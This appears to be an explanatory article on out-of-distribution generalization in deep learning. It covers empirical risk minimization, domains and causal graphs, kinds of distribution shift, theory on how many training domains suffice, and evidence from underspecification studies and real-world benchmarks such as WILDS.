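# Out-of-distribution generalization in deep learning and the role of invariant correlations

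## Training error, domains and causal graphs

Out-of-distribution generalization is a model's ability to predict well on data from a different source than its training data. A model that detects pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital may fail on X-rays from another, where the scanner, the patients and the radiographers' habits differ. The problem is central to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, because these networks can fit almost any regularity in their training data, including regularities that hold nowhere else. The main proposal for dealing with it is to rely on invariant correlations, which are relations between the input and the answer that stay the same across sources. Stating this proposal exactly requires some terms from statistical learning and causal modelling.

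### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning starts from examples whose correct answers are known. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses the example of predicting from a student's homework grades whether the student will pass the final exam. Each student in last year's class is an example with an input $X$ (the grades) and a label $Y$ (pass or fail), and the aim is to find a rule $f$ that predicts a new student's label from the grades alone. The rule can be a threshold if the input is one average grade. With five separate grades, each student is a point in a five-dimensional space, and the rule can be a flat surface that divides the space into a passing side and a failing side. A neural network is a rule of the same general kind, but it has many more adjustable numbers (its parameters) and often takes the pixels of an image as its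 input.

A loss function measures how bad each mistake is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The squared loss, common when the label is a number, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. Other losses may suit a particular problem better. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, where calling out the fire brigade for nothing costs 2,000 kroner. The alarm should ring when the probability of a fire exceeds about one in 1,500, and in a more expensive house it should ring at an even lower probability.

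The quantity that everyone would like to make small is the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs and labels:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

We cannot compute the true risk because we don't know $P$, but we can compute the average loss on a sample of $n$ examples, which is called the empirical risk or training error. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk, in the hope that its true risk is also low. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, considered ERM as one of two principles for estimating a function from data and used zip code recognition as an illustration. For a neural network, ERM is usually done by gradient descent, in which a program computes which way to move each parameter to lower the training error, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats.

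*Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), describes the ideal prediction rule under the standard losses. Under the squared loss, this rule returns the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$, the average label among all cases with that input. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, it returns the probability of each label given the input. A well-trained classifier therefore approximates $P(Y \mid X)$, where $P$ is the distribution the training examples came from.

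A low training error doesn't show that a model will do well on new cases. A rule that gives every new case the label of the most similar training example has zero training error, since each training example is most similar to itself, but it may still do badly on new cases. This gap is called overfitting, and the standard precaution is to divide the data into three sets. The training set is for fitting the parameters, and the validation set is for choosing between candidate models or deciding when to stop training. The test set stays untouched until the choice is final. It is necessary because the chosen model's validation score overstates how well it will do on new cases, since the model was chosen partly for suiting those particular validation examples. Seldin warns that anyone who looks at the test error, dislikes it and tries another method has turned the test set into a second validation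 set, whatever the file is called. People do ignore this warning. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

### The assumption of a single distribution

Test error is a reliable estimate of the true risk if all examples, including future ones, are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). Measuring it is then like estimating a coin's bias from many tosses, and the estimate approaches the true risk as the test set grows. If new data come from a different distribution, the test error still estimates the risk on the old one. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that without the i.i.d. assumption, "all bets are off". Acting on a model's predictions can itself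 change the distribution. Seldin mentions predictions of congestion on a network link, which stop being true once somebody uses them to reroute the traffic.

In practice, people make the assumption true by pooling their data, shuffling it and splitting it into training and test sets. Both sets are then random samples of the same pool, so they share a distribution no matter what the pool contains. Shuffling also removes any order the data came in (the file might have been alphabetical, for example). Seldin recommends it as the default, with exceptions such as product reviews sorted by date, where one may want to see how well a model trained on early reviews performs on later ones. But shuffling doesn't guarantee that data from outside the pool will have the same distribution, and it erases the information about where each example came from.

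MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits for more than twenty years, shows how mixing data from different sources can discard useful information. The American standards institute NIST had collected training digits from Census Bureau employees and test digits from 500 high school students in Maryland, whom it deliberately chose as a new and difficult population. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts an early evaluation of 46 classifiers in which the students' digits were significantly harder than the employees'. The makers of MNIST instead wanted training and test sets with similar distributions. As Yadav and Bottou (2019) report in *Cold Case*, they put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of the other 250 into the test set, then filled up both with digits from Census employees. This was careful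 work by the usual standard, since no student wrote for both sets, but it undid NIST's experiment of training on one population and testing on another. The link from each image to its writer was also lost, and Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct the old image processing by trial and error to recover it.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to shuffling data because data are not shuffled in nature, and shuffling them destroys the evidence of how the distribution changes from source to source. Researchers need that evidence to tell a stable pattern from an accident of data collection.

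### Domains, and the cow on the beach

A learner can instead keep data from different sources separate. A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital, one country or one period of time. Many papers call it an environment. Domain $e$ has distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$, so a predictor $f$ has risk $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$ in that domain. Examples within a domain can still be i.i.d., even though the distribution may change between domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the resulting task as using samples from a few training domains to find a predictor that works across a larger set of domains, most of which the learner has never seen. Arjovsky and colleagues judge such a predictor by its highest risk in any domain in the larger set.

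Their thought experiment involves a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Now suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cow pictures show pasture in the first country and 90% in the second.

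If cows and camels are equally common, every camel stands on sand, and every cow not on pasture stands on something beige, the landscape rule is right 90% of the time in the first country and 95% of the time in the second. On the beach, it is wrong about every cow. Pooling the two countries in equal parts gives a single figure, 85% of cows on pasture, which hides the difference between the countries. Keeping the data separate shows that the link between cows and pasture is strong but varies by country, while the shape of a cow presumably does not vary.

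Something similar happens with real systems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. Its top label for a cow on an alpine pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cattle on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Because this evidence was anecdotal, they also built a controlled test from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by motion or heat that biologists leave at a fixed spot. Each location is a domain. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those ten and from nine others in the same region, with the same species. The error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped each image to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The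 error was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so the scenery removed by cropping cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and the crops still include some background.

Newer models still have this problem, including CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a dataset, CounterAnimal, on which CLIP models do decently with animals in their typical habitat but significantly worse with the same kinds of animals against an unusual background, such as a polar bear on grass. It is less clear how much of that drop is due to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points to different errors in the same data, such as a jaguar that the model labels a cheetah even though its prediction depends on the animal and not on the scenery.

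### Representations

A neural network's layers turn an image's pixels into intermediate numbers, called features, and a last step turns those features into a prediction. The features make up the model's representation of its input. Duarte and colleagues call such representations learned because they come from training rather than being designed by hand.

A function $\Phi$ maps the input $x$ to features $\Phi(x)$, and a final step $w$ maps the features to a prediction, so the whole predictor is $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. In the cow network, $\Phi(x)$ might contain one number for how green the picture is and another for the shape of the legs. The final step can give the greenness a large weight, a small one or none, but it cannot recover the greenness if $\Phi$ drops it.

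### Structural equations, graphs and interventions

ERM does not distinguish causes from mere correlates. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the old example of storks and human birth rates. The number of storks may well help predict the birth rate, and that is fine under i.i.d. conditions. But the i.i.d. assumption does not cover the question of whether bringing in more storks would raise the birth rate, because doing so changes the distribution. Answering that question requires a model of which variables affect which others.

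A small example has three variables: how much a person smokes ($X_1$), how damaged the person's lungs are ($Y$, the label to predict) and how much the person coughs ($X_2$). Let each be a number measured from the population average, so that zero means average. The equations, whose form comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, are

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2$$

where $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent random noise with mean zero. Each line is a structural equation: it computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. Ordinary algebra would allow one to rewrite the last equation as $Y = X_2 - N_2$, but that would describe lungs that take their condition from the cough, which is a different (and false) causal model.

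The variables on the right-hand side of an equation are the causal parents of the variable on the left. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, here $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$. Smoking is the only parent of lung damage. It is not a parent of coughing in this model because it affects coughing only through the lungs. The theory usually assumes that the arrows never form a loop. The model also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden confounders, unobserved variables that influence both an input and the label. An example would be polluted air that damages the lungs and separately irritates the throat.

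An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they are. For example, a cough medicine that holds everyone's cough at the average level replaces the third equation with $X_2 := 0$. This removes the arrow from $Y$ to $X_2$, so the cough no longer depends on the lungs. The medicine does not change the damage to the lungs.

Setting the cough to some value is different from observing that value in a patient. Let $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10 and $N_2$ variance 1. Then $Y$ has variance 20 and $X_2$ has variance 21, and if the noise is Gaussian, the best estimate of $Y$ from an observed cough is $\frac{20}{21}X_2$. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough of 4.2 should expect lung damage of about 4. If an experimenter instead uses an irritant to bring everyone's cough to 4.2, the average lung damage in the population remains 0. Setting everyone's smoking to 4.2,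 however, raises both average lung damage and average cough to 4.2.

Each intervention on the causal graph yields a new joint distribution of inputs and label, and so a new domain. For example, a clinic that hands out cough medicine is a different domain from one that does not. Arjovsky and colleagues define the full set of domains as all the distributions that valid interventions on a single model can produce. An intervention is valid if it creates no loops in the graph, leaves the expected label given its parents unchanged, and keeps the noise in the label within bounds.

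Causal graphs are harder to apply to photographs than to clinical data. Arjovsky and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that causation runs between the things photographed, not between pixels. A causal graph for the cow pictures would then have nodes for the animal, its shape and the landscape. The dataset lists none of these as a separate variable, so a representation would first have to extract them from the image.

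## What counts as out of distribution

How well a model does out of distribution depends on which new domains one has in mind. The out-of-distribution risk puts the standard of Arjovsky and colleagues, the highest risk in any domain, into a formula:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is the full set of domains, which contains the training domains. It includes both observable and hypothetical conditions. One of the paper's examples is a domain in which we switch off the Sun.

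Nobody can compute this maximum from training data alone. An experiment in one new domain only gives a lower bound on it: a high error there shows that the out-of-distribution risk is at least that high, but a low error leaves open whether some other domain is worse. Most experiments report accuracy in one new domain or an average over a few, so good results in them are weaker evidence than bad ones. (For a model trained on much of the web, it can be hard even to say which domains are new.)

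### Worst case, average or one target

We can also measure the average risk $\mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}[R^e(f)]$, where $Q$ is a probability distribution over domains, or the risk in a single specified target domain, instead of the highest risk. We can see how much this choice matters in the model of smoking ($X_1$), lung damage ($Y$) and coughing ($X_2$), with the same noise variances as before and squared error as the loss.

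One rule predicts that lung damage equals smoking. Its risk is 10 in every clinic, because that is the variance of the noise in $Y$. Another rule also uses the cough, with the weights that work best in an ordinary clinic: $\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{11}X_1 + \frac{10}{11}X_2$. Its risk there is about 0.9. But in a clinic where cough medicine sets $X_2$ to 0, this rule predicts almost no damage for anyone, and its risk rises to about 18.3.

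If one clinic in ten hands out the medicine, the cough rule has an average risk of about 2.6 and a worst-case risk of 18.3. The smoking rule's risk is 10 on both measures, so the cough rule is better on average and the smoking rule is better in the worst case. A doctor who needs a model for one particular clinic only needs to know whether that clinic hands out the medicine. A model chosen for its average risk can therefore rely on correlations that hold in most places, one chosen for its worst-case risk needs correlations that never fail badly, and one chosen for a known clinic can use whatever works there.

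The worst case also depends heavily on how far $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ extends. Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions that set $X_2$ to any value, such as a million. Any linear rule that gives the cough a nonzero weight then has unbounded risk.

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object to both the average and the worst case. Predictors that do well on average can do badly in many domains, they argue, while predictors built for the worst case tend to be too conservative, because they guard against conditions that are unlikely to occur. They propose to minimize the level of risk $t$ that a predictor stays within in a fraction $\alpha$ of domains:

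$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\{R^e(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case (apart from domains with probability zero), and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the median domain. In the clinic example, the cough rule has a risk of 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 18.3 at $\alpha = 0.95$, so the choice of rule depends on whether failure in one clinic out of ten is acceptable. $Q$ is usually unknown, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate the spread of risks from the training domains. Their guarantee is tight only when there are many training domains.

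### Kinds of shift

Since $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, two domains can differ in any of four factors. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) names each type of difference. In the table, $e$ and $e'$ are two domains.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P^e(X) \neq P^{e'}(X)$, with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed | Two US states have the same rules for food stamps, but households in one are poorer |
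| Concept | $P^e(Y \mid X) \neq P^{e'}(Y \mid X)$ | Two states have similar households but different rules for food stamps |
| Label | $P^e(Y) \neq P^{e'}(Y)$, with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed | Pneumonia is more common in winter, but looks the same on an X-ray all year |
| Input given the label | $P^e(X \mid Y) \neq P^{e'}(X \mid Y)$ | A hospital buys a new scanner, which changes how both healthy and diseased lungs look |

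Covariate shift is the mildest of these in principle, because the ideal prediction for each input stays the same. Reddy and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary maximum likelihood training has the best possible worst-case performance under covariate shift if the model family contains the true relation. In practice, a model may still do worse after the shift, because its errors may be largest on the kinds of input that were rare in training.

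Label shift normally changes $P(Y \mid X)$ as well as $P(Y)$, so the four kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a shadow appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a shadow has it with probability 50%. If only 2% have it, the probability falls to about 16%, although X-rays of sick and healthy lungs look the same as before. Anyone who knows the new frequency of the disease can use Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities without retraining the model. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, a survey by Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), uses a coarser scheme with only covariate and concept shift.

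The kind of shift depends on where the change enters the causal graph. Let $U$ be an unobserved variable whose distribution differs between domains. If $U$ affects only the input and the input causes the label, the result is covariate shift. If $U$ affects only the label and the label causes the input, the result is label shift. But $U$ may be a hidden confounder, such as the polluted air mentioned earlier. Moving from the countryside to a city can then change the amount of coughing, the amount of lung damage and the relation between them. Reddy and colleagues point out that $P(X,Y \mid U)$ stays fixed in this case, but this helps little when the learner's data do not include $U$.

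### New kinds of input and changed correlations

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li et al., 2022) divides shifts in a way that fits image data better. It assumes that some features of an image determine its label, such as the shape of an airplane, and that others do not, such as the airplane's colour or whether it is flying. Shifts in the features that do not determine the label are of two kinds. In diversity shift, some feature values occur in only one of the two domains, training or test. In correlation shift, the same values occur in both domains but go with different labels.

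Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions in the training and test domains, $S$ the set of feature values that occur in only one of them, and $T$ the set of values that occur in both but predict the label differently. The two measures are

$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If every training photograph shows grass or sand and every test photograph shows snow, the diversity shift in the background is 1. Now suppose that half of all handwritten digits are red and half are green in both domains. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green digits are below five, while in the test domain 10% of red digits and 90% of green digits are. The correlation shift is then 0.8, even though the test domain has no new colours. The square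 root in the formula for correlation shift gives little weight to features that are rare in either domain.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses this split and describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, which the formulas do not quite support. For example, a second hospital may have more old patients than the first, while both have patients of every age and age predicts the disease equally well in both. This is covariate shift, but both measures are zero. Ye and colleagues also assume that the labelling rule never changes, so their scheme leaves out cases like the food-stamp rules.

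Real datasets do not come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which domain each labelled example came from, then compute diversity shift and correlation shift on the features it learns. They tested this method on coloured digits. As they made the link between colour and digit in the test domain more like the one in training, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, while the diversity shift stayed at 0. When they instead turned the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was 0.

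Most of the standard datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in the camera-trap photographs and in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST (the coloured digits) and in a modified version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

How well an algorithm compares with ERM can depend on the type of shift. Ye and colleagues tested 15 methods designed for out-of-distribution generalization, and none consistently beat ERM on both the diversity-shift and correlation-shift datasets. Two methods did better than ERM overall under correlation shift but worse under diversity shift, and three did the opposite. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST, against 29.9% for ERM, but 85.4% on CelebA, against 87.2% for ERM. The ranking is rough because it counts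 only whether a method's accuracy falls outside ERM's error bar on each dataset. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, the researchers also used data from the test domain to choose between versions of each model, which is impossible when the test domain is unknown.

### Adaptation, detection and adversarial robustness

Liu and colleagues define out-of-distribution generalization as generalization to a test distribution that differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. In the related problem of domain adaptation, the learner has some data from the target domain, often without labels. For example, a hospital might send a thousand of its own X-rays before anyone has diagnosed them.

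A common approach to adaptation is to find a representation whose features have the same distribution in both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can enforce the wrong invariance. If people smoke more in the target region, a method that forces the distributions to match would have to discard or distort smoking, the variable that causes the lung damage.

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing unfamiliar inputs so that the system can reject them or pass them to an expert. The detector does not have to label them correctly. Detection cannot replace generalization, because a correlation can change without any input looking unusual. For example, patients with no cough are common in the training data, so $X_2 = 0$ does not indicate that this clinic hands out medicine. Liu and colleagues also distinguish out-of-distribution generalization, which normally keeps the same set of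 labels, from open-set classification, where test examples come from new classes.

Adversarial robustness is about an attacker who changes individual inputs slightly, for instance by altering the pixels of a photograph so little that a person would not notice. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f(X + \delta), Y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. Here the maximum is inside the expectation: the attacker picks the worst small change for each example. In the out-of-distribution risk the maximum is outside, so the worst domain is the same for all examples but may be very far from the training data. No small change to the pixels turns a cow on a pasture into a cow on a beach, and a network that resists every small change may still label cows by their background.

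### Why some assumption is necessary

No learner can guarantee low error in new domains without an assumption that links them to the training domains. Suppose that in every training domain all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, and that the learner sees only the labels 1 and 0. In world A, 1 means "cow" and 0 means "camel". In world B, 1 means "grass" and 0 means "sand". Each training example is as likely in world A as in world B, so the learner produces the same predictor in both.

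The test domain contains only cows on sand. The correct label is 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so every prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. The predictor's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Collecting more photographs, even from many more countries, does not help if none of them shows a cow on sand. A person would guess that the labels refer to animals, but that assumption does not come from the data.

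A model can fail even on familiar inputs if a new domain follows different rules. For example, two states may share the same food-stamp rules while a third has different ones, and no amount of data from the first two would reveal the difference. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *Rural Readiness*. If all the observed patient populations are identical and an unobserved one is very different, there is little reason to expect that what the learner found in the observed populations will hold in the unobserved one. Eastwood and colleagues likewise call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ.

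### How many domains are enough

One possible assumption is that training and test domains are random draws from the same large collection, such as all the hospitals in a country. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, add only one more: among the rules the learner can choose from, at least one has a reasonably low error, say below 30%, in every domain. They do not assume a causal graph or any particular similarity between domains. (Invariant risk minimization does assume more structure, and the number of domains it needs depends on that structure.)

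Their answer builds on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that pass every student above some threshold grade have VC dimension 1, because changing the threshold can pass or fail any single student, but no threshold passes the weaker of two students and fails the stronger.

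The domain shattering dimension applies the same idea to whole domains. Fix an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. The rules shatter a set of domains if, for every subset, some rule has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ in every domain in the subset and above $\tau$ in every other domain in the set. For two hospitals, this requires a rule that works in both, a rule that works in neither, and for each hospital a rule that works only there. We then can't infer from a rule's success in one hospital whether it works in the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the rules can shatter.

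The learner picks the rule whose highest error in any training domain is lowest. With $n$ training domains, and enough examples from each to measure the errors accurately, the fraction of all domains in which this rule's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a dimension of 10 and a tolerance of 5% failing domains call for about 200 training domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove a lower bound that nearly matches, though for a slightly stricter error threshold and after adding a few specially constructed domains to the collection.

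Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, one rule has an error of 30% in every domain, while another has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 50% in the rest. ERM on the pooled data picks the second rule because its average error is 25%, although it does no better than chance in half of the domains.

For a fixed margin, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension, so any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense can also generalize across domains, given enough of them. The domain shattering dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension, and it is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike. But it is generally hard to compute, and since large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, the general bound is of little use for estimating how many hospitals a real medical network must be trained on.

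The random-draw assumption is also strong. It treats each new domain as a typical member of a collection that the learner has already sampled, so it is still an i.i.d. assumption, but about domains instead of examples. Liu and colleagues say something similar about federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train a model together and researchers assume that new participants resemble the old ones.

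Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop this assumption. In their October 2026 paper, they study how to build diagnostic tools for rural populations with data from large research hospitals, and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. No absolute guarantee is possible in this setting, so they use a relative one. They consider all the rules whose error is at most $\beta$ in every training domain, and require the learner to do nearly as well in any target domain as whichever of these rules does worst there. This guarantee is useful only if the training domains are informative enough that all these rules do well in the target. In the example with cows and camels, a rule based on the ground does as well in training as one based on the animal, so the guarantee permits an error of 100% on cows in the sand.

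The only assumption is that some rule has an error of at most $\alpha$, a number smaller than $\beta$, in every training domain. It need not do well in the target. With $k$ training domains and VC dimension $d$ (no longer the domain shattering dimension), the total number of labelled examples the learner needs in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2} \cdot k\,d$$

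The factor $k$ appears because a rule may fail in just one training domain, and only data from that domain can show the failure. If the comparison also includes rules that fail in a small fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, the learner can test a random selection of domains, and the factor becomes $1/\gamma$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma = 1\%$, it falls from 1,000 to 100. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the worst rule in the larger set may be worse.

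This result is also useful when domains are random draws. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, but the total number of labelled examples need not grow with the number of domains. A project with a fixed budget for labels could therefore label a few examples from each of many hospitals, if it can tolerate failure in a small extra fraction of those hospitals.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, a few labelled examples from the target do not reduce the amount of training data the learner needs. Such examples start to help only when there are about enough of them to learn from the target alone. This result is about specially constructed hard cases, and the problem may be easier in real hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao leave open whether unlabelled data from the target could reduce the number of training domains needed.

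## Why held-out accuracy does not measure it

For the distribution it came from, a held-out test set gives a guarantee that we can put in numbers. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on $n$ X-rays that played no part in training and come from the same distribution $P$ as the training data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the error rate on these X-rays, $\hat{R}(f)$, is likely to be from the true risk $R(f)$:

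$$\Pr\big(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 held-out X-rays from one hospital, a classifier's measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy at that hospital with probability at least 95%. This holds for any classifier, whether it relies on the lungs or on a mark that the scanner prints in the corner. Testing on 100,000 X-rays from the same hospital would shrink the margin to about 0.4 points, but it would not show how accurate the classifier is at any other hospital.

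Theorists have extended the guarantee to a second distribution $P'$ by adding a distance between the two:

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{P'}(f)| \le d(P, P')$$

Here $d$ can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to the same event. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that such bounds allow accuracy to vary widely unless the distance is small. If each hospital's scanner prints its own mark on every X-ray, no X-ray from one hospital could have come from the other. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows any accuracy at the second hospital.

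### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is an epidemic model in which each infected person initially infects $\beta$ others per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day, so early case counts determine only this difference.

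For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, including any days that the forecaster holds back as a test. But at the peak, about 6% of the population has the disease in the first version and about 15% in the second. Which version the fitting program returns depends on the value of $D$ it starts from.

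A model can also fail because the training data conflict with the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, so the best predictor for the training distribution had to use them, and every well-trained network would share this defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, a predictor without the defect may do just as well on the test set, but the pipeline doesn't favor it.

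D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for image recognition, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the network's initial parameters. Their held-out accuracy was almost identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

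They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test photographs with artificial corruptions. On heavily pixelated photographs, the mean accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large as before. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about ten points apart. Held-out accuracy did not help predict which copies would do well, since the confidence intervals for its correlation with accuracy on the corrupted photographs all included zero.

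The seed mattered less in some other tests. When the corruption only changed the brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies had a mean accuracy of 25.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Nearly all of the damage there came from the shift itself, and another seed would not have avoided it. The copies did make different mistakes, though: two of them disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs on average, against 25% of the ImageNet photographs from the same classes. (Some of this is to be expected, because models that are often wrong have more chances to be wrong in different ways.)

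The same thing happened with a network for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on images from the United States and India, changing only the random initialization of the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the ten models on images from a camera type absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random diseased eye than to a random healthy one.

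The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in sample size (287 images against 3,712; one-sided $p = 0.007$). They also compared the calibration of two of the models, that is, whether about 30% of the eyes to which a model gives a 30% probability of disease are diseased. The two models were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above some probability could therefore refer quite different numbers of people depending on the model's random seed.

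D'Amour and colleagues have weaker evidence on skin conditions. Ten models varied more than sampling noise would explain for one of four skin types ($p = 0.03$), but this could easily happen by chance across four tests, and they call the result exploratory. A much larger experiment used genetic data to predict the pressure inside people's eyes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that a model can use one in place of another, so the researchers built 1,000 predictors that used different combinations of these variants. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their errors varied far more on people classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

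### Gaps between real hospitals, cameras and regions

Pixelated photographs are an artificial test, but *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the shift comes from how people gather data in practice. One, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small tissue images from five hospitals, in which a model has to recognize tumours. Another has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps. In both, the test images come from hospitals or cameras absent from the training data.

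On all ten datasets, models trained in the ordinary way were substantially less accurate out of distribution than in distribution, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. For example, one model that classified land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. The training data included both regions, though in unequal amounts, and the test images were from later years.

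The accuracy gap on hospital slides is hard to express as one number because it varies so much between models. Miller and colleagues trained many models on Camelyon17, and those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists traces of the staining among the features that may help a model at the training hospitals and mislead it elsewhere.

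WILDS does not show how common such gaps are, because Koh and colleagues chose only datasets in which accuracy drops. They also examined several in which it did not drop appreciably, including images for self-driving cars from different places and restaurant and shop reviews by different users. But the datasets they included are realistic, and artificial tests are not a good substitute. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS as evidence that large gaps remain on natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

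### Accuracy on the line

Held-out accuracy can still be a good guide for comparing models. Miller and colleagues tested this by training many models on one dataset and measuring each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution (in-distribution accuracy) and on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution accuracy). They plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training examples to large neural networks.

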